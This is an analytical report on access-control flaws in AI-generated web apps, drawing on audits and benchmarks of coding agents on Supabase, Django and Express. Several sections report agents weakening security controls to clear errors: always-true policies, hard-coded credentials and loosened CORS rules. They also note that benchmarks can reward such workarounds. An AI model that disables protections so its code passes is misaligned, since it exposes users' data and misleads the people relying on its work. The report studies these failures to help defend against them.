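According to the 2025 vulnerability record, Lovable disputed it on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. The company was more conciliatory on X, where it wrote that its security was not yet where it wanted it to be and that it would keep improving. When Crissy Field's results appeared in November 2026, Lovable called them a known, industry-wide configuration problem with the use of Supabase.

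Supabase's head of information security, Bil Harmer, described security as a responsibility shared between the company and its customers, according to Infobae. He said Supabase notifies affected customers when it detects a problem, and that the company had not had access to UpGuard's research.

Supabase says that customers control the configuration, but for apps made with Lovable, "customer" could mean Lovable or the person using it. Supabase's *Customer Stories* presents Lovable as a customer and says that people who build on Lovable never ask for a database, and that Lovable decides what the app needs, starts the Supabase project and builds the tables. If customers control the configuration, then Lovable is at least one of those customers. In the vulnerability record, Lovable argues that responsibility lies with the person who typed the description, who may not know that there is a database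 to protect.

That argument was somewhat stronger in 2025, when Albergotti wrote that Lovable gave users a way to connect to Supabase. A user who connects a database service at least learns that the app uses one. Even then, Albergotti pointed out, an inexperienced user might not know what to ask about security.

The researchers differ on who is responsible for securing these apps. Palmer took the problem to Lovable's chief executive, and the resulting vulnerability record names Lovable's product, not the 170 apps. Crissy Field said that even on an easy-to-use platform, an expert still needs to review access permissions before an app handles confidential data. That advice is sound for companies that have an expert, but much of Lovable's appeal is that people can publish an app without one. Origo reports UpGuard's explanation that many of the creators don't know about the database's security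 settings.

Lovable's claim that the problem affects the whole industry is partly right, since UpGuard didn't limit its scan to Lovable apps. UpGuard's 9,104 databases with personal data amount to about 3% of the domains it checked, while Crissy Field found readable email addresses in 21% of Lovable's Supabase projects. The methods differ too much to attribute that gap to Lovable, but the figures also don't show that Lovable's apps are no worse than others on Supabase.

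The three parties also differ in how much they can fix. The owner of an invoicing app can repair one database, and only after learning that it needs repair. Lovable can change how it creates tables and policies in every new app, and Supabase can change the starting permissions for all new projects, including those made with other tools. When Supabase tested its RLS guide, it chose to represent a user "who wouldn't catch a security mistake themselves". If that describes many users, telling them that they control the configuration won't protect the data they collect from other people.

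## How generated code gets around a protective default

Generated code can let one user read another user's invoice even when the framework or database refuses access by default. The default may not apply to the request. An exemption meant for a public page, such as a price page, may be so broad that it also exposes the invoice. Or the rule that decides the request may not restrict access to the invoice's owner. A vendor's change to the default would directly fix only the first of these problems.

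### Three points of failure

For a private operation, let *s* be the chance that the default is not in force, *x* the chance that an exemption is too wide, and *g* the chance that the rule in force doesn't express the needed restriction. On the three kinds of stack, they could look like this:

| Failure | Supabase | Django REST framework | Express with a login gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default not in force (*s*) | RLS is off and the role has a grant | The project has no global permission setting | The route comes before the gate |
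| Exemption too wide (*x*) | A handler uses the service key for every request | The invoice view has `AllowAny` | The list of public paths includes `/invoices` |
| Rule too weak (*g*) | The policy tests only for a login | The view requires a login but not ownership | The gate requires a login and the handler checks nothing |

An always-true policy on the invoices table could count as an exemption or as a weak rule. The total is the same either way, as long as nobody counts the policy twice.

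If the three failures are independent and any one of them is enough to expose the operation, then:

```
exposure = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − x)(1 − g)
```

With invented values of 0.05 for *s*, 0.10 for *x* and 0.20 for *g*, exposure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 31.6%. If a vendor made the default impossible to switch off, *s* would fall to zero, but exposure would still be 28%. Reducing *g* to zero instead would lower exposure to 14.5%.

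The benefit looks larger in a test that sends only anonymous requests. Requiring a login is enough to stop a visitor, so suppose *g* is zero for visitors and 0.20 for Bob. Removing *s* then cuts visitors' access by almost a third, from 14.5% to 10%, but Bob's by about a ninth, from 31.6% to 28%.

The formula overstates exposure in an app with several layers of protection. If the default isn't in force but the handler itself checks who owns the record, Bob is still refused. Liu and colleagues' account of broken access control also suggests that *g* depends on how fine the needed restriction is. Their account includes control over individual properties within a record, which is the level that failed when users could edit the `is_admin` column in their own profiles.

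### When one failure makes another more likely

Independence is a convenient assumption, but there is little reason to expect it. An agent that forgets the global permission setting may also be the one that forgets ownership checks. With the same three values, the amount of overlap changes both the total and the benefit of removing *s*:

| How the failures overlap | Exposure | Exposure without *s* |
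|---|---|---|
| They never affect the same operation | 35% | 30% |
| They are independent | 31.6% | 28% |
| They overlap as much as possible | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, every operation where the default is off also has a weak rule, so switching the default on would not protect any of them from Bob. The formula is exact, without assuming independence, if a researcher measures *x* only among operations where the default is on, and *g* only among those that also have no overly broad exemption.

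Displacement means that reducing *s* causes *x* or *g* to rise. In the invented example, the benefit of removing *s* disappears if *x* rises from 10% to 14.5% or *g* rises from 20% to 24%. The reduction hypothesis predicts the opposite. If refusals led agents to write better rules and *g* fell to 15%, exposure would drop to 23.5%.

Failures can also spread from one operation to the next. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that all five agents tested copied flaws from existing code, and that neither warnings against copying bugs nor general security reminders completely prevented this. The agents could often identify the same flaws when they reviewed the code afterwards. In the invoicing app, an agent that finds `AllowAny` on one view may well repeat it on the next five. Exposed operations would then cluster in fewer apps, so the rate per app can't be calculated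 from *s*, *x* and *g* alone.

### The audit of 200 deployed apps

The best data on where these failures occur come from an audit by Deng and colleagues. They searched GitHub for traces of the tools Claude Code and Lovable, and kept projects in which AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, including 8,695 web apps. They found working public deployments for 984 of the web apps and chose 200 of those at random.

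Two coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every app and produced 11,150 raw reports. After removing duplicates and flaws that AI hadn't introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. A validation agent traced each one through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers then checked these by hand and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

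The human review makes false alarms less of a concern here than in a raw scan, but missed flaws are harder to rule out. Two outside researchers audited 20 of the projects without seeing the reports and found nothing new, so Deng and colleagues estimate a miss rate below 15%. That bound is based on the number of projects, so it's better read as a limit on the share of projects with at least one flaw that the audit missed and the outside researchers would have caught. The audit method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in a deliberately insecure practice app.

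The audit found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 apps (91%). Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 flaws across 64% of the apps. The audit didn't count the operations that needed a restriction, so we can't calculate the share of those operations that lacked one.

### One configuration flaw in 339

Deng and colleagues also recorded which part of the app contained each flaw:

| Part of the app | Broken access control | All flaws |
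|---|---|---|
| Backend code | 261 (77%) | 625 (53%) |
| Frontend code, which runs in the browser | 77 (23%) | 426 (36%) |
| Configuration | 1 (0.3%) | 135 (11%) |

At first, this looks like strong evidence against displacement. If missing authorization decisions had moved from handlers into policies and settings, the configuration row should contain more than one.

However, the paper never defines "backend" or "configuration". Developers usually write Supabase policies in SQL files stored with the rest of the project's code, so an auditor could reasonably call them backend code. Django's settings file is written in Python, so it could go in either row. In a Supabase app with no handlers, an auditor could even assign the fault to the frontend code that sends the query, although the fix belongs in a database policy. The number of access-control flaws in policies and settings could therefore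 be one, or well over a hundred.

The choice of category adds some uncertainty, but most of it comes from what the researchers counted as backend code. An overly permissive setting could appear under security misconfiguration, and a leaked service key under cryptographic or authentication failures. Those three categories contain 65 configuration flaws. Even if all 65 were really access decisions filed in the wrong category, configuration would account for only 66 of 404, or 16%.

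Generated code can get around a protective default only if the app has one. The paper lists React, Vite, Tailwind CSS and shadcn/ui as the predominant technologies, all of which are mainly tools for building the user interface. It doesn't report how many apps had a backend that refused access by default. In an Express app without such a default, a handler with a forgotten check hasn't bypassed any protection, and any number of the 261 backend flaws could be forgotten checks like this.

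The single configuration flaw is weak evidence against displacement. Someone with the underlying dataset could test for displacement much better by separating apps with a protective default from those without one and sorting the flaws by the file that needs repair.

### New guards on old code, and guards weakened to clear an error

Deng and colleagues' analysis of causes is more informative than their table of locations. Two researchers examined the code, comments and commit history behind each flaw and sorted the flaws by cause into eight groups, two of which directly concern defaults.

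In 110 cases, the agent applied a security measure in one place but not everywhere it was needed. In one app, the agent wrote an API key check and attached it to a new group of routes under `/api/v1`, leaving eleven older handlers outside that group unprotected. An agent can also add a route that bypasses protection the rest of the app already has. Both are failures of *s*, since the guard exists but doesn't cover the request. About two thirds of these flaws were of high or critical severity.

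An app-wide key check would have covered the eleven old handlers, which is a point in favour of global defaults. It would also have rejected requests from every existing client that sent no key. An agent would then have had to update those clients or add exemptions, and *x* would have become the term to monitor.

In 100 cases, the agent had weakened or bypassed a control to clear a visible error. One agent added the login route with fixed credentials to get around a Supabase error. Others relaxed the rules on which websites could call an API because a browser had blocked a request. In the formula, such a repair raises *x* or *g*. These cases are the clearest evidence in the study that displacement happens. Of these flaws, 77% were of high or critical severity.

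Getting around a protective default probably isn't the main source of missing authorization. The paper describes the group of 100 flaws as mainly access-control flaws but doesn't give a number. Even if all 100 were, at least 239 of the 339 access-control flaws would have another cause.

For that calculation, researchers could recognize error-driven weakening only if the history contained some sign of the error. If an agent met a refusal, wrote an always-true policy and committed the finished feature, the history would show only the policy. The researchers might have put that flaw in the much larger group of unstated security rules. The true number of weakened controls is therefore probably above 100, but nobody can tell from finished code by how much.

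### Replaying the tasks

To find out what reduces these flaws, Deng and colleagues chose 70 of them and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They asked an agent for the same feature again, without mentioning the security problem, and checked whether the same or a similar flaw came back. They repeated this three times for each flaw under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

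The baseline was GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range model, with a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. Each of the other conditions changed one thing. Two were particularly effective, a security skill (written security instructions that the agent loads) and a request that the code be ready for production. The percentages below are the share of runs in which the flaw returned:

| Cause of the flaw | Flaws in the audit | Baseline | Security skill | "Ready for production" |
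|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security rule the request didn't state | 658 | 24.2% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| Insecure design chosen for a quick demo | 174 | 31.0% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Protection not applied everywhere | 110 | 13.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Control weakened to clear an error | 100 | 48.1% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Security step left to the user | 72 | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Temporary code never finished | 50 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
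| Invented technical fact | 13 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Insecure instruction in the request | 9 | 8.3% | 0% | 25.0% |
| All | 1,186 | 25.7% | 11.9% | 11.0% |

Weakening a control to clear an error was the hardest flaw to avoid, appearing in 13 of 27 runs at baseline. The skill and the prompt each cut that to seven, but the 27 runs came from only nine tasks, so this drop could be chance. The overall results are much better evidence that the measures work: flawed runs fell from 54 of 210 to 25 with the skill and 23 with the prompt.

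The flaw became more common when the researchers added technical instructions to the prompt, returning in 45.7% of all runs and 55.6% of those involving an error. They concluded from the agents' traces that the agents followed the specification more literally and relied less on their own security judgement. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did no better than the baseline overall, with the flaw returning in 26.2% of runs, but did somewhat better on the tasks involving an error, at 37.0%.

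The chance that an agent responds to any given refusal by opening access too widely is probably lower than 48.1%, because the researchers selected these nine tasks after an agent had already weakened a control in each of them. The repairs in the earlier invented example of default-allow and default-deny apps depended on that general chance. The results also cover only whether the flaw returned, not how often the requested feature worked, so an agent that broke the feature could count as having avoided the flaw.

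Deng and colleagues kept every task on its original stack under all eight conditions, so their results can't show whether a framework with a protective default would have prevented the flaw or changed its form. The natural extension would be to move some of the tasks to a second stack with the opposite default. Of everything they tested, the security skill comes closest to a default because the user installs it once and never has to mention it again. But the agent still has to act on the skill's written advice, and in 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent had explicitly recognized the risk.

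Repairs can also add new flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which an agent's code passed two levels of verification but failed to achieve its security purpose. In 52 of them (31%), the agent's repair introduced a vulnerability that the original code didn't have. Ten of those repairs put a secret, such as a password or signing key, directly into the code. The 31% is a share of these failures, so it doesn't measure how risky an average repair is.

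*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) gives a possible reason why ownership rules are hard to repair. Rashidi asked open-weight models to fix short insecure programs, and they succeeded in 77% of 131 attempts. They were most reliable when the fix was a standard replacement, such as a safe way to build a database query, and least reliable when they had to add a check missing from the original program. In 16% of attempts, they removed the insecure code without adding the protection. None of the programs tested authorization, but whoever writes the code also has to think of adding an ownership check, so a similar weakness seems likely.

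### Protections that models switch off or never connect

Spring Security enables protection against cross-site request forgery by default. It rejects a form submitted without the expected token, and one line of configuration clears the error by disabling the protection. This protection isn't an authorization check, but it is a good place to look for models that turn off a protective default.

There is little evidence that generated code disables protective defaults. Rashidi asked six models for a Spring login configuration and writes that some of them disabled the default protection, but the paper's tables record no such case in the 12 model-written samples. The tables do record it in one of eight human answers from Stack Overflow, reported as 12%.

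Twelve samples also can't establish that models never disable the protection. If they disabled it 20% of the time, a sample of 12 would contain no cases about 7% of the time. Rashidi's detector searches for text patterns, and Spring offers more than one way of writing the line, so the detector could have missed some cases. Disabling the protection isn't always a flaw, because an API whose callers attach a token to each request themselves may not need it.

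There is stronger evidence that models build a protection and then fail to connect it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports a test in which the security company DryRun asked three agents (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT 5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to build two apps, without giving them security guidance. One app was a multiplayer racing game that used WebSockets, connections that stay open so the server and browser can exchange messages at any time.

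All three agents wrote correct login middleware for the game's ordinary web requests, but none applied it to the WebSocket connections. Every codebase also defined a limit on how many requests a user could send, but no agent connected it. A reviewer who searched any of the three games for login middleware would have found it working properly, even though anyone could open a WebSocket without logging in.

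Suppose the invoicing app used a WebSocket to tell Alice when a client had paid. An agent could protect every ordinary route with a gate but leave the payment messages open to visitors, which would be another failure of *s*. A framework could prevent this by applying one gate to both kinds of connection. Reminding agents to write a login check would help less, since the agents had already written one.

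DryRun reported 143 issues, with at least one in 26 of the 30 sets of changes the agents submitted. These totals deserve some caution because DryRun sells code review and found the issues with its own product. The missing WebSocket check is more persuasive because all three games lacked it and a reader of the code could easily confirm that.

### The check that denied logged-in users

The exam-writing app that Taimur Khan examined on Lovable had a check in force, but it was the wrong way round. In Khan's words, quoted in TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, the logic was: "if you're a logged-in user, deny access". The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes the same reversed logic. Written as an Express gate, the correct and reversed versions would differ by one character:

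```
if (!req.user) return res.sendStatus(401);   // stops visitors
if (req.user)  return res.sendStatus(401);   // stops customers
```

Khan counted more than 18,000 exposed user records, including those of teachers and students. According to TechRadar, people who had not logged in could also change credit balances and send bulk email. Six of the app's 16 flaws were critical.

This is an extreme failure of *g*, because the app's rule was the opposite of the restriction it needed. Requiring the developer to declare a rule would not have helped, since the app already had one. A scanner that only looked for a check before the data access would have passed the app. Sending one request as a logged-in user and another as a visitor would have exposed the mistake, since both would have received the wrong response.

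If the database had also independently compared the caller with the owner of each record, visitors would have received no records even after the reversed check let them through.

Khan thought the error might have slipped through because nobody properly reviewed the generated code. Lovable replied that every project includes a free security scan before publication, and that acting on the results is up to the developer. A scan is a reasonable safeguard against a missing policy, but to catch a reversed condition it would have to analyze what the check does, or send requests and compare the responses.

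### Counting the bypasses directly

Counting permissive settings in generated code would measure *x* and *g* more directly than any of these studies does. There seems to be no published count of `AllowAny` in model-written Django REST framework projects. Producing one would be fairly easy, although someone would have to separate endpoints that should be public, such as price pages, from those that should not, such as invoices, and also look for empty permission lists.

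*I Audited 9 Vibe-Coded Apps in 24 Hours*, a small audit by the maker of a scanner for such apps, reports that all nine had RLS enabled on their core tables and that eight had always-true policies, written as `USING (true)`. Displacement would produce this pattern, in which the default is on but the restriction is missing from the rule. Supabase staff, by contrast, kept seeing agents skip RLS altogether.

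Nine apps are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. Some of the policies may have been on tables meant to be public. The author also had a product to sell. Most importantly, like the larger scans, this one had no comparison group of apps built on another stack.

In *We scanned 40 AI-built production apps*, Birol_Dev found that one app included its service key in the code it sent to every visitor. Birol_Dev makes a scanner, and chose the apps from showcase pages and lists of hackathon winners. One app in 40 is 2.5%, but even if the sample had been random, the true rate could be as high as about 13%.

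A leaked key is the most dangerous form of this bypass but probably not the most common. A scan of the browser code can't detect a server handler that uses the key without checking ownership, so a researcher would need each app's source code to count such handlers.

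## Why the prescribed stack changes a benchmark's result

Benchmark researchers, unlike people scanning live apps, have all the source code and know which stack each app uses, because they usually choose it. Their choice affects the result because a model told to build the invoicing app in Supabase faces a different security problem from one told to build it in Express.

### What the stack decides

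Before the model writes any code, the stack fixes the default, the place where an ownership check belongs, how familiar the model is with the tools, and the feedback it gets after leaving out a rule. Three of these four can be compared directly:

| | Express with no gate | Django REST framework with global `IsAuthenticated` | Supabase without automatic grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operation with no rule | Open to everyone | Open to anyone with an account | Closed to everyone |
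| Usual place for the ownership check | Handler or middleware | Queryset and permission class | SQL policy |
| What an agent sees if it forgets the rule | A working page | A working page, once it logs in | An error with a suggested grant |

A model's familiarity with a stack is harder to compare, because outsiders rarely know exactly what its training data contained. The data probably contains many more handlers that check ownership than SQL policies that do. It may also describe an older version of a tool.

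Two projects on the same stack can have different defaults. A new Supabase table created by SQL could be open to visitors in a project created in April 2026 and closed to them in one created that autumn. A benchmark that specifies only "Supabase" could therefore become harder or easier when somebody updates the installation.

### A ranking that depends on the mix

Suppose two models build the same set of apps, half of them on a default-allow stack and half on a default-deny stack. In this invented example, the figures are the share of tasks in which each model omits a necessary check:

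| Model | Default-allow tasks | Default-deny tasks | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 22.5% |

B wins on the first stack, A wins on the second, and they tie on an even mix. By the weighted average introduced earlier, if *d* is the share of default-allow tasks, then:

```
A's rate − B's rate = 15d − 15(1 − d) percentage points
```

When 80% of the tasks are default-allow, model A omits a check in 33% of tasks and model B in 24%. When only 20% are default-allow, A omits a check in 12% of tasks and B in 21%. A benchmark designer could therefore reverse the ranking of the same two models by changing the mix of tasks, even if the tests contain no mistakes.

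The tie at 22.5% also hides that a protective default makes A much safer but B only slightly safer, a difference that matters to users. Perhaps A writes the correct rule when the default blocks access, while B tends to open access too widely, but the rates alone can't establish that.

Existing benchmarks don't have an even mix of framework defaults. The BaxBench frameworks with published access-control rates all leave new routes open by default, while another recent benchmark uses only Supabase. The hypothetical A and B could easily rank in opposite orders on these two benchmarks.

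### Vibe Code Bench and the cost of a strict policy

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold et al., 2026) tested 16 models on building complete web apps from plain-language specifications. The published scores cover 50 of the benchmark's 100 specifications. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the tests, though newer models have since replaced all 16.

Every app uses React and Vite for the frontend and Supabase for the backend. The researchers prescribed this stack because the apps were otherwise too varied to evaluate consistently. Models can add an Express server, but only for work that Supabase can't do, such as handling payments with a secret key.

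The prompt includes more advice about access than an ordinary user would give, with instructions to use the public key for anything users do, write appropriate RLS policies, and never disable RLS. But RLS is off by default on tables created with SQL, so a model could follow the last instruction and still leave the data unprotected.

The models also had a tool called `get_advisors`, which returns security notices such as warnings about missing RLS policies. Tran and colleagues don't report how often the models used it, but the models made about 95% of their calls to five of the other 21 tools. A small share of calls doesn't prove that the models didn't use the advisor, because one call near the end of each build could be enough to reveal a missing policy.

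The benchmark doesn't evaluate security vulnerabilities, so we can't tell from this how many apps were exposed. An automated agent opens each app in a browser and clicks through a list of steps, called a workflow, as a user would. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed.

Some workflows check restrictions that users can see. In a sample specification for Zeeter, a social network, guests may read public posts but not interact with them. The browser agent signs out, tries to like a post, comment on it and follow its author, and checks that the app blocks each action or asks for a login. An app that only hid the "Like" button would pass the check on likes, even if its `likes` table accepted anonymous requests.

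The Zeeter specification also has an object-level rule that members can edit and delete only their own posts. The stated purpose of one workflow is to verify this rule, but all eight of its steps use a single account. The agent creates, edits and deletes a post, and no second member tries to edit or delete it. In the invoicing app, this would be like checking that Alice can edit invoice 17 without logging in as Bob to see whether he can edit it too.

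The pass mark allows some workflows to pass even when the backend fails to enforce a restriction they test. An eleven-step workflow with one failed step scores 91%, which is a pass. The guest workflow has only nine steps, so a single failed restriction makes it fail.

An app that is too strict, by contrast, loses points directly. Of the failed workflows in apps that started successfully, 14.8% failed because the app or database blocked something it should have allowed, most often through a misconfigured RLS policy. Another 20.4% are labeled authorization issues, but the examples given are broken sign-ups, broken logins, and users who couldn't get the right role. These failures also kept out people who should have had access.

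A model could get past a misconfigured policy by making it always true, or by using the service key, which the benchmark supplies for administrative tasks. Either workaround could score as well as a careful repair, so a developer who chose a model by its score wouldn't know whether it tends to repair policies safely.

Models that used the browser more while building tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. But testing the app in a browser reveals Bob's access only if the agent creates a second account.

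### SusVibes and the code already in the repository

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach with a benchmark called SusVibes. In each of its 186 tasks, an agent must add a feature to one of 100 existing Python projects, which average 1,186 files each. Each project's developers chose its stack, often years ago.

Each task comes from a real vulnerability that a human programmer introduced and someone later fixed. The researchers took the version before the fix, removed the code for the vulnerable feature, and had a language model write a request for that feature that didn't mention security. They then ran functional and security tests on the agent's code. People checked the security tests and rewrote those that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution.

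The two benchmarks therefore differ in nearly every respect that matters for a default:

| | Vibe Code Bench | SusVibes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A nearly empty project with Supabase running | A large existing project |
| Security advice in the main runs | Instructions about RLS and keys | A general reminder to follow good practice |
| Existing protection | Whatever the Supabase installation supplies | Different in each project |
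| Is authorization scored? | Only restrictions visible in the browser | In some security tests, with no separate rate |

Agent frameworks running Claude 4 Sonnet did best at producing working features. With the SWE-agent framework, 57.0% of the model's solutions worked, but only 11.8% both worked and passed the security tests, so about 79% of the working solutions were insecure. The researchers chose only features that a human had previously got wrong, so this rate isn't an estimate for ordinary features. It also covers many faults unrelated to authorization.

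Even the broken access control category is too broad to isolate missing authorization. It includes faulty authorization, path traversal, cross-site request forgery and server-side request forgery. MITRE's "missing authorization" isn't among the benchmark's 79 weakness types. A missing ownership check could still appear under a related label, such as the one for changing a record number to reach someone else's data. Zhao and colleagues give no rate for authorization alone.

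It is also hard to tell which checks the surrounding code already enforces. The projects include Django, Django REST framework, FastAPI and Flask. Tasks in those projects involve repairing the framework itself, so they don't show whether a model building an invoicing app would add the right permission class. Other projects are finished applications, such as the content-management system Wagtail, where a new feature may inherit existing login checks. The results don't separate the projects by what their defaults protect.

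One task shows how a protection can depend on the code an agent is asked to write. The `aiohttp-session` library keeps users logged in and lets a developer set a maximum age for each session. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that read this limit and the session's start time but never compared them, so an old session cookie would keep working indefinitely even if the developer had set a strict limit. This is an authentication fault, but a permission setting could fail the same way if the code beneath it ignored the setting.

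The number of files a fix spans may matter too. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced 87 working solutions to tasks where the reference solution changed a single file, and 20 of them were secure. Only two of its 19 working solutions were secure where the reference solution changed several files. Nineteen solutions are too few to establish a pattern, but if it is real, a stack that keeps policies apart from handlers could be harder for agents.

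SusVibes also reports a real reversal like the one between models A and B, but between types of software rather than stacks. It compares security only on tasks that every model in the comparison got working. In tasks labelled broken access control, 33.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions for developer tools were secure and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were. For AI projects, the figures were 0% and 50%. These percentages could come from two or three tasks, so they don't prove that either model is better in either field.

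The effects of security hints also aren't directly comparable across benchmarks. Naming the relevant weakness raised the share of SusVibes solutions that were both working and secure only from 11.8% to 15.1%, a much smaller gain than Farinha found on BaxBench with Claude Opus 4.5. The existing repositories used in SusVibes may be harder to work with, but the models also differed, and the SusVibes agents had already received a general security reminder.

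### What agents choose for themselves

Outside benchmarks, the user often leaves the choice of stack to the agent. According to Clubic, which cites the news site BleepingComputer, UpGuard stated in its September 2026 report that Supabase is the database Claude Code recommends most. Clubic doesn't say what UpGuard based this on, and Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, leaves the statement out of a detailed account of the same report.

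The best available data only partly support it. Amplifying, a company that studies coding agents and sells services to makers of developer tools, asked Claude Code open-ended questions in real projects without naming any tools. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, collected 2,430 choices in this way, using three models and four types of project. Amplifying's *Databases* gives the results for the 125 database questions with a usable answer:

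| Database | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 73 | 58.4% |
| Supabase | 30 | 24% |
| SQLite | 20 | 16% |

Supabase came first in only one project, a React app called InvoiceTracker. Amplifying reports that Sonnet 4.5 chose it there 53.3% of the time, Opus 4.5 76.9% and Opus 4.6 84.6%. These percentages fit 8 choices out of 15, 10 out of 13 and 11 out of 13, which would account for 29 of the 30 times that Claude Code chose Supabase.

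UpGuard's statement could still be right if it covers only hosted databases. PostgreSQL and SQLite are database software, not hosting services, so Supabase was the most frequently chosen hosted database in this study. UpGuard may also have used newer data, since the study dates from February 2026.

Claude Code's choice between PostgreSQL and Supabase often determines where it has to write authorization checks, even though Supabase runs Postgres. A typical Next.js app with its own Postgres database needs the ownership check in its server code, while a React app that calls Supabase directly needs it in a database policy.

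Even these studies limit the agent's choice, because each project already has a language and usually a framework. The same is true of Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), which put the same questions to two agents in five projects, including one in Rails and one in Go.

Later work by Amplifying suggests that the choice of stack also depends on who made the agent. OpenAI's Dots agents defaulted to OpenAI's own platform, which runs on Cloudflare, while Meta's Muse used four different stacks. Some models also chose different tools when the researchers asked the same questions in Chinese instead of English. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong attributes such choices to training data, the agent's environment, vendors' influence and users' settings.

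### Why a free choice measures two skills together

If each model chooses its own stack, its omission rate depends on both the stack it chooses and how well it codes. Suppose model A from the invented example picks the default-deny stack 80% of the time and model B picks it 20% of the time. A's overall omission rate is then 12% and B's is 24%, even though A has the higher rate on a default-allow stack.

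For a user who leaves everything to the agent, 12% and 24% are the right figures to compare. A company that already uses Express needs the rates for that stack instead, where A leaves out a check in 40% of tasks and B in 25%.

Splitting the results by chosen stack doesn't fully solve the problem. Almost all of Claude Code's Supabase choices were for one React project, so its Supabase apps would differ from its other apps in more than the database. If the React apps were simpler, Supabase would look safer than it is. A researcher can avoid this by first recording which stack each model chooses, then assigning stacks at random and measuring how the model codes in each.

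### A test that would isolate the default

Random assignment of stacks would still change the default, the tools and the feedback all at once. To isolate the default, a researcher needs to change one setting within a single framework. In Django REST framework, that setting could be the global permission class, with the same model, application and framework version in every run. Combining it with stated or unstated rules gives four groups:

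| | Access rules unstated | Access rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| `AllowAny` | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Global `IsAuthenticated` | Group 3 | Group 4 |

In groups 1 and 3, the request lists only features. In groups 2 and 4, it also states the access rules in ordinary language, such as "only the owner and people the owner has shared it with may read an invoice", without explaining how to enforce them. Several people should agree beforehand on which operations a sensible developer would make private, so that the researchers don't count a missing check as an omission when the request was ambiguous.

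The agent should be able to run the app, see its errors and fix them, with the same time limit in every group. The researchers would save the first version that starts and the final one. If an operation refuses Bob in the first version but lets him in after a repair, that is direct evidence of displacement. If an agent deletes `IsAuthenticated` from the settings, the analysis should keep the app in its original group, because such deletions are among the effects the test is meant to measure.

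For the probes, Alice would own invoice 17 and share it with her accountant for reading only. The correct answers are:

| Operation | Visitor | Alice | Accountant | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View the price page | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Find invoice 17 in a list | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Read invoice 17 | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Download its PDF | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
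| Edit invoice 17 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Create an invoice in Alice's name | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

Twelve of these 24 requests should succeed and twelve should fail. An app that refuses everything has no exposures but wrongly blocks twelve requests. An app that requires a login for all five private operations but never checks ownership has seven exposures and no wrongly blocked requests. The report should give both counts for every app, including those that fail the functional tests, and list results for visitors separately from those for Bob and the accountant.

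A script should judge the results from the data, as in the live probes described earlier, because a language model is a riskier judge. When Tran and colleagues tested evaluators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 86.4% of steps, but GPT-5.2 agreed on only 36.1%.

The effect of the default is the difference between groups 1 and 3 when the prompt doesn't state the rules, and between groups 2 and 4 when it does. If the default lowers exposure only when the rules are unstated, it is making up for missing instructions, and a sentence in the prompt might work as well. If it lowers exposure in both cases, a developer has reason to use the default and state the rules.

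To detect a drop from 30% to 20% in the share of exposed apps, the test would need about 290 apps per group, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. If each group built 20 specifications 15 times each, that would give 300 apps per group, or 1,200 in all. Apps built from the same specification will resemble each other, so the analysis should compare the groups within each specification.

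New builds are a better use of the money than repeated tests of the same build. Tran and colleagues had three models build six apps five times each, and separately graded a fixed set of apps five times. Differences between builds accounted for 74% to 93% of the variation, depending on the model. In their main experiment, an app built by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $8.69 on average, so 1,200 similar builds would cost about $10,000.

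The Django setting only controls whether login is required by default, so the test should probably have a counterpart on Supabase that could also affect Bob. The researchers could switch automatic RLS on or off for new tables while keeping the database version and grants the same. With RLS on and no policy, Alice can't see even her own invoices, so the agent has to write a policy or find a way around RLS.

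None of the benchmarks and audits described so far makes this comparison. Vibe Code Bench includes repeated builds but uses only one stack and doesn't score exposures. SusVibes, Deng and colleagues' replays and Supabase's own benchmark vary what the agent is told but don't switch a default on and off.

A study that Amplifying (2026) dates to April may come closer to testing the effect of defaults. It gave Claude Code and Codex six development tasks that left the security defaults unspecified, then ran 33 exploit tests on the results. Repeating the tasks with one relevant default on and then off would test that default's effect.
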